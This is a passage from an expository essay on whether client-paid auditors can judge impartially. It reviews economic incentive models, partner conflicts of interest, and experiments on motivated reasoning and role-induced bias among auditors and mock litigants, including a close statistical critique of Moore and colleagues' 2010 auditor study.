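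This argument requires clients to care whether their auditor is honest. Antle and colleagues point out that 94% of companies on the New York Stock Exchange published audited accounts before federal law required them to. Lenders and investors charge more when they cannot trust a company's figures, so an honest company gains from hiring an auditor they trust. Pritchard (2005), in *The Irrational Auditor and Irrational Liability*, says auditors earn their living by renting out their reputation. He also cites research on the profession's former peer review system, in which audit firms inspected one another. Firms with adverse reviews lost 6.8% of their clients, while firms with clean reviews gained 3.5%. These figures make the 5% loss in the example plausible.

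The 1997 report gave figures for what the six largest US audit firms could lose. Their audit revenue was more than $6 billion in 1996, and their partners had over $3.5 billion of capital invested in the firms. Judgments, settlements and legal defence cost them $1.08 billion in 1993, or 19.4% of their accounting and auditing revenue. Insurance recoveries, net of premiums, reduced this to 11.9%. In 1992, awards and settlements came to $186,000 per partner, when the average partner earned $212,000. Legal costs also helped bankrupt Laventhol & Horwath, once the country's seventh-largest accounting firm.

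Those losses are large, but only those that honesty would have avoided count in the rule. Since 1972, plaintiffs had alleged a lack of independence or objectivity in 9% of claims against the six firms. Some of the others may have followed careless audits, or good audits of companies that failed anyway. The early 1990s were also unusually expensive for auditors. Claims against the six firms fell from 203 in the 1990–91 insurance year to 109 in 1995–96, although unreported small settlements may explain part of the drop. Pritchard writes that after the scandals at Enron and elsewhere, many law professors blamed auditors' lapses partly on a Supreme Court decision and an act of Congress that had reduced the threat of lawsuits during the 1990s.

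Evidence on reputation is mixed too. Pritchard cites a study in which the share prices of Arthur Andersen's other clients fell after the firm admitted shredding Enron documents, as expected if investors valued its name. The firm then collapsed after a criminal indictment. But Chicago Booth's *Do Audit Firms Care about Reputation?* lists scandals that did less damage. KPMG kept its federal contracts after a record fine over tax shelters in 2005. The insurer AIG repeatedly rehired PwC, although its shareholders had sued PwC more than once. These clients may have thought the firms had improved, but a company that needs one of the four largest firms cannot easily punish every firm it distrusts, so L may be smaller than the size of a firm's business suggests.

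Reputation also restrains only auditors who already have a good one. In a model by the economists McLennan and Park, auditors with a reputation for honesty refuse bribes and charge higher fees. Disreputable auditors are equally able, but they accept bribes because they would not gain a good reputation even if they kept refusing.

At the SEC hearing, the law professor John Coffee described the traditional auditor as a "gatekeeper" whose expected legal liability was far greater than the benefit of going along with any one client. But he thought this described the past. Audit firms had come to earn much more from consulting, and he saw a strong need to limit what they could sell to the companies they audited. In terms of the rule, consulting had raised V. So someone may believe that incentives can keep auditors honest and still think the present ones are inadequate.

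### A partner can gain when the firm loses

In the 1990 case DiLeo v. Ernst & Young, which Pritchard quotes, Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that two years' audit fees "could not approach" what the firm would lose if people believed it covered up a client's fraud. He recognised that the audit partners' interests might differ from the firm's. But they would share none of the gain from the fraud, and covering it up would end even a promising career, so he concluded that joining in would have been "irrational".

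Miller (1992), in *Do We Need to Consider the Individual Auditor when Discussing Auditor Independence?*, used a model to show how a partner's interests can differ from the firm's. A partner may want to keep a client that is a net loss to the firm if the partner's benefit from that client exceeds their ownership share of the profit.

Suppose the firm in the example has 100 partners who share its losses equally. The partner in charge of the oven account bears 1% of the $2.06 million expected penalty, or about $21,000. Losing the account would cost that partner $100,000 in future pay, so an honest report costs them $50,000 on average. The partner is therefore better off signing, even though objecting would be best for the firm.

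The firm can close this gap with a personal penalty. Assuming the same chance of exposure, delay and discount rate, exposure would have to cost the partner about $715,000 more, roughly three and a half years' pay at the 1992 average. Dismissal could easily cost a 45-year-old partner that much. The threat of dismissal would not deter a partner who planned to retire before the restaurants defaulted.

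Antle and colleagues recognised that one person's misconduct can damage everyone else in a firm. They mostly left the problem to the firms, which have reason to monitor their own staff and do so through second-partner reviews, partner rotation, checks on personal investments and internal consultation. Pritchard is less confident in this monitoring because most shortcuts never cause visible harm, so it is expensive and will miss some of them. He also cites evidence that Andersen's lead partner on the Enron audit appeared to work only on Enron, which effectively left that partner with one client to protect while the firm had many.

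### How economists and the profession answer the psychologists

Kleinmuntz also argued that psychologists had left out auditors' selfish reasons to resist a client. He thought these reasons were strong and included auditors' standing with colleagues, their performance ratings and the threat of a lawsuit or an SEC investigation.

But a real audit brings larger gains from bias than a laboratory experiment does, as well as larger penalties. A participant in the lawsuit experiments had less than $10 to gain from a biased judgement, while Ruth's firm has a $2 million client to keep. Kleinmuntz's argument therefore works only if the penalties grow faster than the gains.

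Kleinmuntz also answered the objection that an auditor may ignore a remote risk, telling the SEC that the risk looks different to the people running the firm. If each audit has a 1-in-200 chance of leading to a lawsuit, Ruth may reasonably never think about it. But a firm with 400 independent audits a year has about an 87% chance of at least one lawsuit. Its leaders can't ignore that, so they set up reviews and performance measures that Ruth does notice. This is probably the best reply to the claim that auditors play down distant harm, because it doesn't require each auditor to think that far ahead.

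Auditors may learn to avoid the bias. Kleinmuntz thought they could correct early mistakes as evidence came in, as long as their first decisions were not irrevocable. Antle and colleagues also list careful selection and training among the firms' safeguards. Both arguments depend on what the firm rewards and what its staff get to see. A firm that promotes partners for keeping clients will select for that, and an auditor who wrongly accepts an estimate may never find out. Kleinmuntz acknowledged that researchers knew little about how the desire to protect a reputation affects biased decisions in long relationships.

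Some in the profession accepted the psychology but thought it was nothing new. Accounting Today's *Paper's findings not new to profession* responded to the Harvard Business Review article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore. It agreed that no law would eradicate bias, but argued that strict rules on auditing and consulting could make biased audits much harder to carry out. Philip Laskawy, a former chairman of Ernst & Young, gave a more traditional defence in Knowledge at Wharton's *Do High Consulting Fees Compromise the Independence of CPA Firms*. He called independence a state of mind and said that partners would generally never approve something improper for a large fee, because their firm's reputation mattered too much. This defence addresses deliberate misreporting, which was not the psychologists' main complaint.

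Defenders of the system also pointed out that few audits visibly fail. Zoe-Vonna Palmrose, an auditing professor, and Ralph Saul, a retired insurance executive, served on the Panel on Audit Effectiveness, set up by an AICPA-funded body. In *The Push for Auditor Independence* (2001), they reported that the panel had examined a large sample of audits and found no evidence that selling consulting services to the same client impaired them. In about a quarter of the cases where a firm did both, the other services had improved the audit. Antle and colleagues had found that at most three of 610 claims against the six largest firms alleged that such services had compromised the auditor's independence.

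This is decent evidence that consulting was not causing frequent, flagrant failures, but much weaker evidence that client-paid auditors are impartial. Clients paid for their audits whether or not they also bought consulting, so comparing the two groups cannot show how being paid by the client affects auditors. Investors are also unlikely to sue over a bias that neither they nor the auditor has noticed. The SEC replied that the danger lay in the "gray area", where pressure from clients is subtle.

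A low failure rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how many accounts were wrong before the audit. If 97% of companies prepared sound accounts, an auditor who approved everything without looking would be right 97% of the time. It would be more useful to know how often auditors object when the accounts are wrong, but nobody can calculate that from lawsuits and bankruptcies alone.

### What the models assume about judgement

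Antle and colleagues explicitly assume that an auditor first works out from the evidence what is probably true, uninfluenced by self-interest, and that incentives affect only what the auditor then decides to do. The 1997 report explains the first step with Bayes' theorem, the probability rule for revising a belief in light of new evidence.

The same report acknowledges that managers' financial interests can lead them to misstate their accounts "consciously or unconsciously", but it does not consider whether auditors' interests might have the same effect. If motivated reasoning affects auditors too, self-interest influences how they update their beliefs. If Ruth sincerely believes the 4% figure, she never compares what she would lose by being honest with the penalty for a false report, because she doesn't think her report is false.

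The rule would still describe deliberate misreporting, and raising p or L would still deter it. But it no longer follows that good incentives lead to impartial audits, because an auditor with every reason to report honestly can still sincerely report a biased belief.

However, part of the economic view still holds, because a firm can respond to a bias its auditors cannot see in themselves. Suppose unconscious bias leads the firm with 400 clients to issue four wrongly favourable reports a year, each carrying an expected penalty of $2.06 million. A new review team with no stake in the accounts would catch two of them. Giving those two clients bad news would cost the firm an average of $1 million each, but it would avoid about $4.1 million in expected penalties. The firm would therefore gain from hiring the team if it cost less than about $2.1 million a year, even though nobody has knowingly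 signed a false report.

The firm has this reason to look for bias only while correcting a biased report costs less on average than leaving it alone. That would no longer be true if each client were worth more than about $4.1 million. The firm would then do better financially with a weak review team, and its leaders might sincerely persuade themselves that the existing team was good enough.

Pritchard thinks auditors' closeness to managers makes them prone to errors that are very hard to overcome. If so, huge damages punish firms for mistakes they cannot realistically prevent, and shareholders pay through higher audit fees. He proposes that auditors should be liable for securities fraud only when they knew the accounts were false. This would remove much of the reason to pay for the review team. That would matter only if such teams can catch biased judgements, and Pritchard is more pessimistic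 about this than Kleinmuntz.

The dispute is mostly about penalties. Whether a larger p or L can improve Ruth's reading of the evidence depends on present bias and on beliefs that have already shifted. Lowering q or V, by contrast, reduces her reason to please the client. If the oven company could not dismiss Ruth's firm for five years, she would have less to gain from deliberate misreporting and less reason to hope that 4% was right.

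## The audit researchers' view: bias is real but depends on conditions that can be changed

Many audit researchers reject the claim that impartial judgement is impossible, because they think working conditions that a firm can change determine how biased an auditor's judgement becomes. Even if the oven company keeps paying Ruth's firm and the penalties for a false report stay the same, the firm could change who reviews her work, what it praises her for and what she must write down before accepting the 4% forecast.

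Mark Nelson of Cornell University, who made the best-known reply of this kind, had also helped to show that the bias exists. In a 1996 experiment, Hackenbrack and Nelson found that auditors allowed more aggressive accounting, which stretches the rules in the company's favour, when a client posed little risk to them than when it posed a lot. Zhou (2018), in *Counteracting the Directional Influence of Incentives on Auditor Judgment*, cites this as evidence that auditors' judgements lean towards their incentives. The experiment also shows that the bias changes when the incentives do.

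Experience does not seem to remove the bias. *Ethical Dilemmas in Auditing* describes a test in which 80 experienced auditors from international firms worked through a hypothetical case. They were unintentionally reluctant to issue a qualified opinion because they feared that the warning would push a struggling client into bankruptcy. That fear is partly reasonable and differs from wanting to keep a fee, but investors would miss the warning in either case.

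### Nelson's reply: reforms also change what clients do

In 2006, Moore and colleagues concluded that recent reforms, chiefly the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, were misguided and insufficient. Nelson (2006) replied in *Ameliorating conflicts of interest in auditing* that they had given too little weight to how the reforms affect clients. An audit fails only if managers produce misleading accounts and the auditor accepts them, so a reform can prevent failures by changing either side's behaviour.

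The Act made chief executives and finance chiefs personally accountable for their companies' accounts. If this makes the oven company's managers more cautious, they might forecast a loss of 5% instead of 4%. Ruth may be as eager to agree with them as ever, but an impartial auditor would also accept 5%.

The effect could be large across a market. If managers at 100 companies propose misleading figures and auditors accept 40% of them, 40 sets of misleading accounts reach investors. If fear of punishment halves the number of misleading proposals, only 20 reach them, even though the auditors are as biased as before. However, managers might respond by proposing smaller distortions, which auditors would find easier to accept.

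This is a good argument about the reliability of accounts, which may be what investors mainly care about, but it doesn't show that auditors judge impartially. Bazerman and Loewenstein's claim was about the auditor's judgement, so a more cautious client doesn't refute it.

Nelson wanted further research on both the intended and unintended effects of the reforms. Bazerman and colleagues replied that the audit industry had exploited arguments like his to defend a system that benefited auditors financially. That is a reason to be wary of how the industry uses the research, but it isn't evidence that the research is wrong.

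### King's trust game

Ronald King, an accounting researcher at Washington University in St Louis, reported in *An Experimental Investigation of Self-Serving Biases in an Auditing Trust Game* (King, 2002) that managers' empty promises led auditors to trust the managers too much, and that belonging to a group of auditors countered this. The design and figures below come from the working paper of the same title (King, 2000).

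Business students formed 44 pairs. In each pair, one student played a manager who held 152 units of an investor's money and chose to steal about 48%, 70% or 88% of it. The other played an auditor who received a flat fee of 60 units and had to guess which share the manager had chosen.

The guess determined how thorough the audit was. An auditor who expected the smallest theft paid about 6 units for an audit with a 29% chance of catching the manager, while one who expected the largest paid about 21 units for a 53% chance. If the audit missed the theft, the auditor had roughly a one-in-four chance of paying damages, which grew with the amount stolen.

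If the manager stole the least, the auditor did best by trusting the manager, which left the auditor with about 22 units on average. But if the auditor trusted the manager, the manager did best by stealing the most, and the auditor then lost almost 4 units on average. Standard game theory predicts that both would choose the middle option, leaving the auditor with about 10 units.

King then varied two things. Some managers could try to win their auditor's trust. They first played five practice rounds for a fixed 50 cents each, so they could behave well at no cost, and the auditor then saw their choices. In the 18 or 19 paid rounds that followed, these managers could also promise to steal the least. Economists call such messages cheap talk because nothing binds the sender to keep the promise. The auditors learned how much their managers had stolen only after the paid rounds were over.

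Some auditors also belonged to a group. They introduced themselves to one another, wore name tags, chose a team name and worked on a quiz together. King told them he would post on the board the name of the member with the highest damages.

| Condition | Auditor expected the smallest theft | Manager stole the least | Auditor expected the largest theft | Manager stole the most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
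| No promises, no group | 42% | 24% | 24% | 46% |
| Promises, no group | 68% | 24% | 21% | 62% |
| No promises, group | 31% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| Promises, group | 48% | 25% | 37% | 51% |

Without a group, managers' promises increased auditors' trust, even though most of the promises were false. Managers in this condition promised to steal the least in 192 rounds but kept that promise in at most 49. Auditors trusted them in 72% of the rounds with a promise. Auditors in a group trusted a promise 51% of the time. Their overall rate of trust was 48%, compared with 68% for auditors who had promises but no group, and was not significantly different from the 42% for auditors who had neither.

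King concluded that the group had neutralised the bias, and that the claim of impossibility had to be modified. But he counted only trust above the 42% baseline as bias, and the baseline auditors were already too trusting. Auditors with both promises and a group trusted their managers almost twice as often as the managers deserved. Auditors with a group but no promises were too suspicious, expecting the largest theft in 49% of rounds when managers committed it in 34%. The group made auditors more suspicious but not necessarily more accurate. Investors might still prefer suspicious auditors, since managers stole less when they faced them.

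The game also differs from a client-paid audit because the manager did not pay the auditor and could not dismiss them. Auditors gained if the manager was honest, so they had a reason to hope for honesty, but they lost money if they trusted a dishonest manager. King's result is therefore better evidence about misplaced trust than about the influence of a fee. The group treatment also included the threat of public embarrassment, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from belonging to the group.

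Each condition had only 11 pairs, and King's main tests treated every round as a separate observation. When he counted each pair once, he found the same pattern with weaker statistical significance. The instructions never mentioned auditing or fraud.

The experiment also gives some support to Kleinmuntz's point that later evidence corrects early mistakes. After the paid rounds, auditors saw what their managers had done and played six more rounds. Among auditors who had received promises and had no group, trust fell from 68% to 47%. But this feedback arrived all at once and left no doubt about who had stolen what, whereas Ruth's evidence will be a few late payments each quarter, which the finance director can explain away.

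### The effect of accountability depends on the audience

Firms already hold auditors accountable through internal review. In an experiment by Johnson and colleagues, auditors assessed how likely each of 20 inventory items was to become obsolete. Some expected to have their judgements reviewed and to explain them, while others believed their answers were anonymous. The accountable auditors agreed with one another more and better understood how they had reached their judgements.

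Those are real benefits, but auditors can agree on a biased answer. If every auditor in Ruth's office knows that the partners like to keep clients happy, they may all settle on 5%.

The reviewer's preferences therefore matter. Zhou describes two experiments in which auditors learned their firm's priorities. Peecher (1996) found them less sceptical of a client's explanations when the firm stressed efficiency than when it stressed professional scepticism. Turner (2001) found that the efficiency message also led them to search more for evidence confirming managers' assumptions. Buchman, Tetlock and Reed (1996) studied accountability in auditors' judgements about contingent events, whose outcome is still uncertain. Moore and colleagues cite this last study as evidence that professionals are susceptible to the same motivated biases as other people.

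Moore and colleagues concluded that no single form of accountability would solve the problem. They do not claim that answering to the firm is safer than answering to the client, since a partner who wants to bill more hours may want much the same thing as the client.

Zhou ran a more detailed test in which 149 experienced auditors had to decide whether a client's forecast of revenue growth was reasonable. Slow growth could force the client to write down its goodwill, the amount it had paid for another business beyond the value of that business's separate assets. The auditors could open any of 14 pieces of evidence, whose titles suggested whether the contents would support the forecast. Zhou could therefore see which evidence they looked for as well as how they interpreted it.

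Some auditors learned that their firm worried about expensive investigations of clients' explanations, which gave them a reason to accept the forecast. Others learned that their firm worried about auditors accepting explanations uncritically, which gave them a reason to object. Within each group, Zhou held some auditors accountable for following the auditing standards, reminded others of what they found satisfying in the work itself, and did neither with the rest.

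Zhou's *Mitigating the Influence of Motivated Reasoning on Auditor Judgment*, in a version dated December 2025, found no evidence that accountability reduced bias in how auditors searched for evidence or how they weighed it. Zhou had expected accountability to improve only the search, because the standards are fairly clear about what to look for but vaguer about how to weigh it. The reminder did reduce the bias. Auditors who received it opened relatively more evidence against the conclusion their firm's message favoured, and read the evidence as less supportive of that conclusion. Zhou attributes the improvement to auditors considering more of the contradictory evidence.

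This is encouraging, since a reminder is easy to give. But auditors may stop noticing a reminder that they hear every year, and a message from the firm probably influences them less than the prospect of losing a client. Accountability to a set of standards failed in this experiment, but other kinds might still work, such as accountability to a respected expert whose opinion is hard to guess, which Moore and colleagues recommend.

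Firms also influence auditors by how they talk about good service. In an experiment in *How Better Client Service Performance Affects Auditors' Willingness to Challenge* (Ricci, 2022), auditors who served clients well were less willing than poorer performers to challenge managers' accounting when good service was presented as commitment to a goal. Presenting the same service as progress towards a goal removed this difference, but did not make the good performers more willing to challenge than the others.

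Clients can also pressure auditors by being rude. Mokhtar, Bauer and Hillison found that auditors who had experienced incivility were less likely to challenge aggressive reporting. Prompts to use active coping reduced this effect, while the results for passive coping were inconclusive.

Experiments on willingness to challenge don't show what the auditor believes. Mays Business School's *Spotting Problems vs. Taking Action* (2025) describes research by Emily Blum and Richard Hatfield that separates sceptical judgement (recognising a risk) from sceptical action (doing something about it). Ruth might think 4% is too low and stay silent because the finance director shouted at her. Helping her cope with the shouting might get her to speak up, but it would not change the judgement of an auditor who sincerely believed 4% was right.

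### Precise rules and better questions

Tighter accounting rules can remove only some of the leeway that makes motivated reasoning possible. *The Impact of Rule Precision, Information Ambiguity, and Conflicting Incentives* distinguishes two sources of leeway, a rule that allows several treatments and facts that allow several readings. A regulator can remove much of the first. For example, it could require the oven company to use its average loss rate over ten years, which would settle how much weight to give the recession, but it could not settle whether a restaurant that has just missed two payments will recover.

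Managers can also use a rule's precision to get around it. Suppose a rule required companies to write down any loan that had gone 90 days without a payment. The oven company could ask struggling restaurants for a token $10 on day 89. Ruth could confirm that every payment had arrived, and the accounts would comply with the rule while hiding the loans most likely to fail.

Backof, Bamber and Carpenter (2016), in *Do auditor judgment frameworks help in constraining aggressive reporting?*, tested structured ways of thinking with managers and partners at the four largest audit firms, who applied either more or less precise accounting standards. One framework, based on the recommendation of an SEC advisory committee, was to critically evaluate the pros and cons of alternative accounting methods. It helped auditors restrain aggressive reporting under the less precise standards.

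A second framework added steps in which the auditors thought about the issue at increasing levels of abstraction. This combination helped further across different levels of precision. Backof and colleagues found that it moved auditors' attention away from the client and towards the economic substance of a transaction over its form.

Ruth could use the same approach on the $10 payments. At the most concrete level, she would check whether each payment arrived before day 90. She might then ask what a payment is supposed to show about a borrower, and then why investors need to know which borrowers are in trouble. By then, it would be obvious that the $10 is irrelevant, even though it met the rule. Comparing accounting methods might not have led her to this conclusion, because the rule seemed to leave no alternative to compare.

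Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore may be right to doubt stricter standards, but these findings qualify their doubts. Auditors applying the same standard can reach different conclusions depending on the questions they have to consider, and a firm can change those questions without a new rule.

### How a safeguard can supply justifications

Other questions make bias worse. SAS 90, an American auditing standard, required auditors to discuss the quality of a client's accounting methods with its audit committee. It was meant to make auditors answerable to directors as well as managers, and to have them consider more than whether a method was allowed. Kadous, Kennedy and Peecher (2003) tested what happens when auditors have to assess this quality. According to Zhou, making the assessment strengthened the effect of auditors' existing goals on whether they accepted the client's preferred method.

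Kunda's theory suggests that this happens because a quality assessment gives people time and a reason to look for the justification they need for the conclusion they prefer. Suppose Ruth has to write a page for the audit committee on the 4% forecast. She correctly notes that it uses the most recent data, that the company has applied the method consistently and that it responds quickly to changes in the market. She thought 4% was just about acceptable before she wrote the page, and now she has three reasons to think it is good.

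Listing pros and cons, as in the framework that Backof's group tested, also takes effort but directs it differently. An auditor can assess the quality of one method by listing its strengths, but comparing it with alternatives requires some attention to what the alternatives do better. This plausibly explains why one exercise helped and the other backfired, though the two experiments used different tasks and aren't directly comparable. As a safeguard, a firm could ask Ruth for the strongest case for 8% before she sees the managers' forecast.

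Warning people about a bias can also have odd effects. *The effect of ESG identification on professional skepticism* (2026) examines how far people's identification with environmental, social and governance causes affects their scepticism in audits of companies' reports on those topics. Warning participants about the effect weakened it modestly, but mainly because those who identified strongly, who had been the most sceptical, became less so.

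Some safeguards are simpler. Auditors increasingly use data tests that a colleague has built, and those who inherit a test are less sceptical than those who develop it, apparently because they feel less ownership of it, according to *Inheriting Versus Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors' Professional Skepticism* (2026). A short memo explaining how the colleague developed the test reduced the problem. This loss of scepticism does not depend on who pays for the audit, so changing the payer would not fix it.

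### Reviewers who share the client

Behavioural researchers reply that the firm runs the safeguards and the client pays the firm, so a reviewer who also wants to keep the client may find Ruth's reasons as convincing as she did.

How much this matters depends on how often auditors and reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose auditors like Ruth wrongly accept 40 out of 100 flattering estimates. A reviewer who also misses 40%, but whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs, would let 16 through. A reviewer who shared their bias completely would let through all 40. A reviewer who missed 70% of the auditors' mistakes would let through 28. That review would still help, but it would catch only half as many errors as an independent one.

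The experiments do not show where real firms fall in this range. King's auditors each faced a different manager, and none of them lost anything if a colleague upset a manager. To imitate an audit firm, he would have had to pay the whole group a bonus whenever a manager kept the same auditor. The group might then have encouraged trust, because each member would have wanted the others to keep their managers happy.

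Reviewers can still be useful when they share a client with the auditor. In the experiments by Peecher and Zhou, auditors became more critical when their firm wanted them to be. A firm can want this even when clients pay it, because it has a reputation to protect and could be sued. But the firm may stop wanting it when a client is valuable enough, as seems to have happened when Arthur Andersen's leaders overruled its standards group on Enron.

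Moore and colleagues themselves called for legal and regulatory protection for internal standards groups of this kind, so that the people responsible for a firm's revenue could not overrule them. That protection would make little sense unless some reviewers in a client-funded firm could judge a client fairly.

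## Do hired evaluators believe their slanted conclusions?

With nothing at stake, Ruth would estimate the oven company's losses at 6%, but when the company is her client she puts them at 5%. Suppose a researcher asks her again, promises to keep her answer from the client and her firm, and offers to pay her if it is close to the eventual losses. If she now answers 6%, she knew the better figure and deliberately misreported it. If she answers 5% again, she believes what she reported, and the bias is in her judgement. An answer of 5.5% would mean she believes half of the slant and knowingly added the rest.

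If I is the impartial estimate, B is what she privately believes and R is what she reports, the slant in her report has two parts:

I − R = (I − B) + (B − R)

The slant in a hired evaluator's report can come from biased judgement or from deliberate misreporting. Antle and colleagues' account of auditing assumes that none of it comes from biased judgement, while Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein think most of it does.

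The payment for accuracy gives Ruth a reason to reveal what she already believes, and it may also make her think harder. A few dollars could be enough to get her to reveal her belief, because exaggerating in private earns her nothing. It takes more to get someone to reconsider a file they have already judged.

The researcher also needs a value for I, and can ask neutral experts or compare people working for opposite sides. Spamann (2020) points out in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* that if two groups read the same file and make different predictions, at least one must be wrong. The comparison does not show which one.

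### The motorcycle lawsuit

In the 1990s George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and colleagues used this method in a series of simulated lawsuits, in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. Two participants, one playing the motorcyclist and the other the driver, read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case. Each knew that the other had the same information. A judge had read the same pages and awarded $30,560, but the participants didn't know the figure.

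Autor's MIT lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), give the rules of the 1995 version. Before negotiating, both participants guessed the judge's award, and each earned $1 for a guess within $5,000. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, with $10 of real money representing the $100,000. Every five minutes without agreement cost each of them 50 cents in "legal fees". If they never agreed, the judge's award applied.

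Participants had no reason to exaggerate their guesses, since the other side would not see them and the judge had already ruled. But the motorcyclists' guesses averaged almost twice the drivers' (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997, *Creating Convergence*).

The participants' behaviour also suggests that they meant what they wrote. In one version, Babcock's group had 49 pairs of MBA students negotiate for points towards their course grade. The guesses of pairs who settled were $6,562 apart on average, compared with $41,800 for pairs who did not. A motorcyclist who privately expected a low award would have had little to gain from paying legal fees to wait for it, though some participants may have been bluffing when they held out.

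The researchers tried several ways of removing the bias. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, paying participants for accuracy had no measurable effect, and neither did having them write an essay arguing the other side's case. The researchers also described the bias to participants in detail and tested whether they understood it. The participants then expected their opponent to be biased but thought they would not be biased themselves.

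Babcock and colleagues had more success when they asked half of the MBA students to list the weaknesses in their own case. This cut the gap between the two sides' guesses from $21,783 to $4,676, and the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35% to 4%. If the students had been hiding a sober estimate, listing weaknesses would have given them no new reason to disclose it, so the result supports the idea that they believed their original guesses. However, the instructions also mentioned that plaintiffs tend to expect too much and defendants too little, so some students may have moved their answers toward what the researchers seemed to want. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because plain warnings had failed before.

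In another version, first reported in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), people learned their side only after reading the file, and they showed the much smaller bias. That result is less impressive than it sounds because, in Autor's description, they also guessed the award before learning their role, so they could hardly have favoured a side they didn't yet have. The settlements are more informative. Once people had their roles, they had the same money at stake as everyone else, yet almost all of the pairs settled quickly. Their new interest in the outcome apparently did not undo a judgement they had already formed.

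This fits the claim that bias enters while people weigh the evidence, as does another finding from the same series. Participants rated how important 16 arguments, eight for each side, would seem to a neutral person. They tended to find their own side's arguments more convincing.

The findings of the lawsuit experiments have been replicated reasonably well. Spamann cites Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, as a replication of the original experiments, and other researchers have found similar effects with different cases.

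### Bigger bonuses and a neutral group

A $1 bonus is a weak test of whether people can correct themselves. In *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glöckner (2012) offered €5 for a correct answer. They asked 149 students in Bonn to act as interns for the prosecution or the defence in a case of theft from a company safe. The students read the evidence and spent 20 minutes sketching a speech for their side. After finishing their work in that role, they had to predict how a real German court had decided the same case. Of the prosecution interns, 64% predicted a conviction, compared with 50% of the defence interns.

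In a second experiment, another 92 students could win €100 for a correct answer, although only one in ten would receive the money. They took almost twice as long to decide, so the prize evidently mattered to them. The gap was 16 percentage points (56% versus 40%), compared with 14 in the first experiment. With fewer students, this gap was only marginally significant, so we can't rule out that money makes some difference. But there was no sign that the larger bonus removed the bias.

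Engel and Glöckner also traced how the students reached their predictions. Before the case, the students rated similar pieces of evidence in unrelated everyday stories, and they rated the evidence again afterwards. Their view of the evidence for their side changed very little, but they gave much less weight to the evidence against it. Differences in which documents they looked up did not explain the bias. An auditor affected this way would still have read the recession records in her file, but would give them less weight.

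Students who took longer than most to make their prediction showed no significant bias in either experiment. Thinking for longer may have corrected the bias, or people who were less biased to begin with may have found the question harder. The two researchers did not try to find out which.

By the time these students made their predictions, they had nothing to gain from favouring either side. This casts some doubt on the idea that the distortion comes from wanting a particular conclusion, which is why Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning". A role might lead people to build a one-sided story about the evidence, which then persists after the motive has gone. The error is the same for someone relying on the prediction, but if the role causes it, making the fee smaller or more secure may help less than one would expect.

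In Spamann's own experiment, 391 students in business law classes at two leading US law schools held mock Supreme Court hearings in an insider trading case. Students were randomly assigned to argue for the government, argue for the defendant or play the justice. The justices are a useful comparison because they did not represent either side. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 50% of the government's lawyers predicted that the government would win, compared with 40% of the justices and 20% of the defendant's lawyers. Both groups of lawyers favored their own side more than the justices did, though the data are too noisy to show which group differed more from the justices. Before answering, some students read a reminder to give their opinion as a neutral observer. The gap between the two groups of lawyers was 26 points with the reminder and 31 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

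Spamann says that his result, a gap of 30 points, is consistent with 70% of the students being unbiased. Perhaps 20% would have predicted a government win and 50% a loss whichever side they argued, and only the remaining 30% followed their role.

Lawyers, unlike auditors, are supposed to take sides. An experiment by Simon, Stenstrom and Read, which Engel and Glöckner describe, is closer to an audit because participants were told to be fair and objective. They investigated a case of alleged cheating for either a university or the accused student. Their verdicts still differed by about 17 percentage points, favoring the side they worked for. They also wanted that side to win, even though the researchers had assigned it to them.

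### Auditors and five doubtful accounts

In 2010, Moore and colleagues published three experiments that apply this research to conflicts of interest in business. For the first, they recruited 139 auditors from one of the four largest US audit firms, with an average age of 29 and five years' experience. Nine later asked the researchers to leave out their answers.

Each auditor read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. In one, a sports retailer had sold one-year, three-year and lifetime memberships and counted the whole $1.28 million as this year's revenue. In another, a company had bought a losing football team for $200 million and recorded $212 million of goodwill. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor. The others read that they were working for a potential investor in the company.

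On average, the company's auditors approved about 1.5 of the five cases (29%), while the investor's auditors approved about 1 (21%). If the employer made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about one in 27 such experiments (p = .037). Auditors' age and experience made no difference to their answers.

This is evidently the same experiment that Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore used in their 2002 article, which also described 139 auditors and five cases. According to Accounting Today, the article reported that the client's auditors were 30 percent more likely to find that the accounts complied with the rules. The published approval rates of 29 and 21 percent imply that they were 38 percent more likely, and the nine withdrawals might explain the difference. Both figures are relative. The absolute gap was 8 percentage points, so reading "30 percent more likely" as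 a 30-point gap would overstate the effect almost fourfold.

The auditors also gave their own figure for each case, and the evidence for bias is weaker here. Moore and colleagues put these figures on a common scale, with higher scores better for the company. The client's auditors averaged 0.07 and the investor's −0.10. The paper reports this difference as not significant, with F(1,125) = 4.07 and a p-value of .081. These numbers are inconsistent, because an F of 4.07 with those degrees of freedom implies a p-value of about .046, just below the usual threshold of .05.

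If the two groups were about equal in size, the published averages and standard deviations for the valuations give an F of roughly 3.4 and a p-value of about .07. The same calculation for the approval rates gives an F of 4.4, almost exactly the 4.45 in the paper. The F for the valuations is therefore probably the misprint, and the result was probably not significant, though it is borderline either way. The valuation result matters more for the question of belief, because an auditor's own valuation is closer to a private judgement than the decision to approve someone else's.

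The experiment also tested Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore's claim that endorsing a slanted figure is easier than proposing one. Half of the auditors had to work out their own figure before they saw the company's. If approving the company's figure was the problem, this should have reduced the bias, but the order made no significant difference.

The 8-point gap may understate what happens in a real audit, because no client existed, nobody could lose a fee and the auditors did not have to justify their answers. They also had unusual reasons to be strict. All of them had recently come from the collapsed Arthur Andersen, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The wording of the cases may also have blurred the comparison. As printed, the valuation questions refer to everyone as an external auditor, including those supposedly working for an investor. In several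 cases, the investor's auditors also read that the company is a regular client of KPMG. The paper does not name the firm that supplied the participants, but if it was KPMG, those auditors may have felt some loyalty to the company as well.

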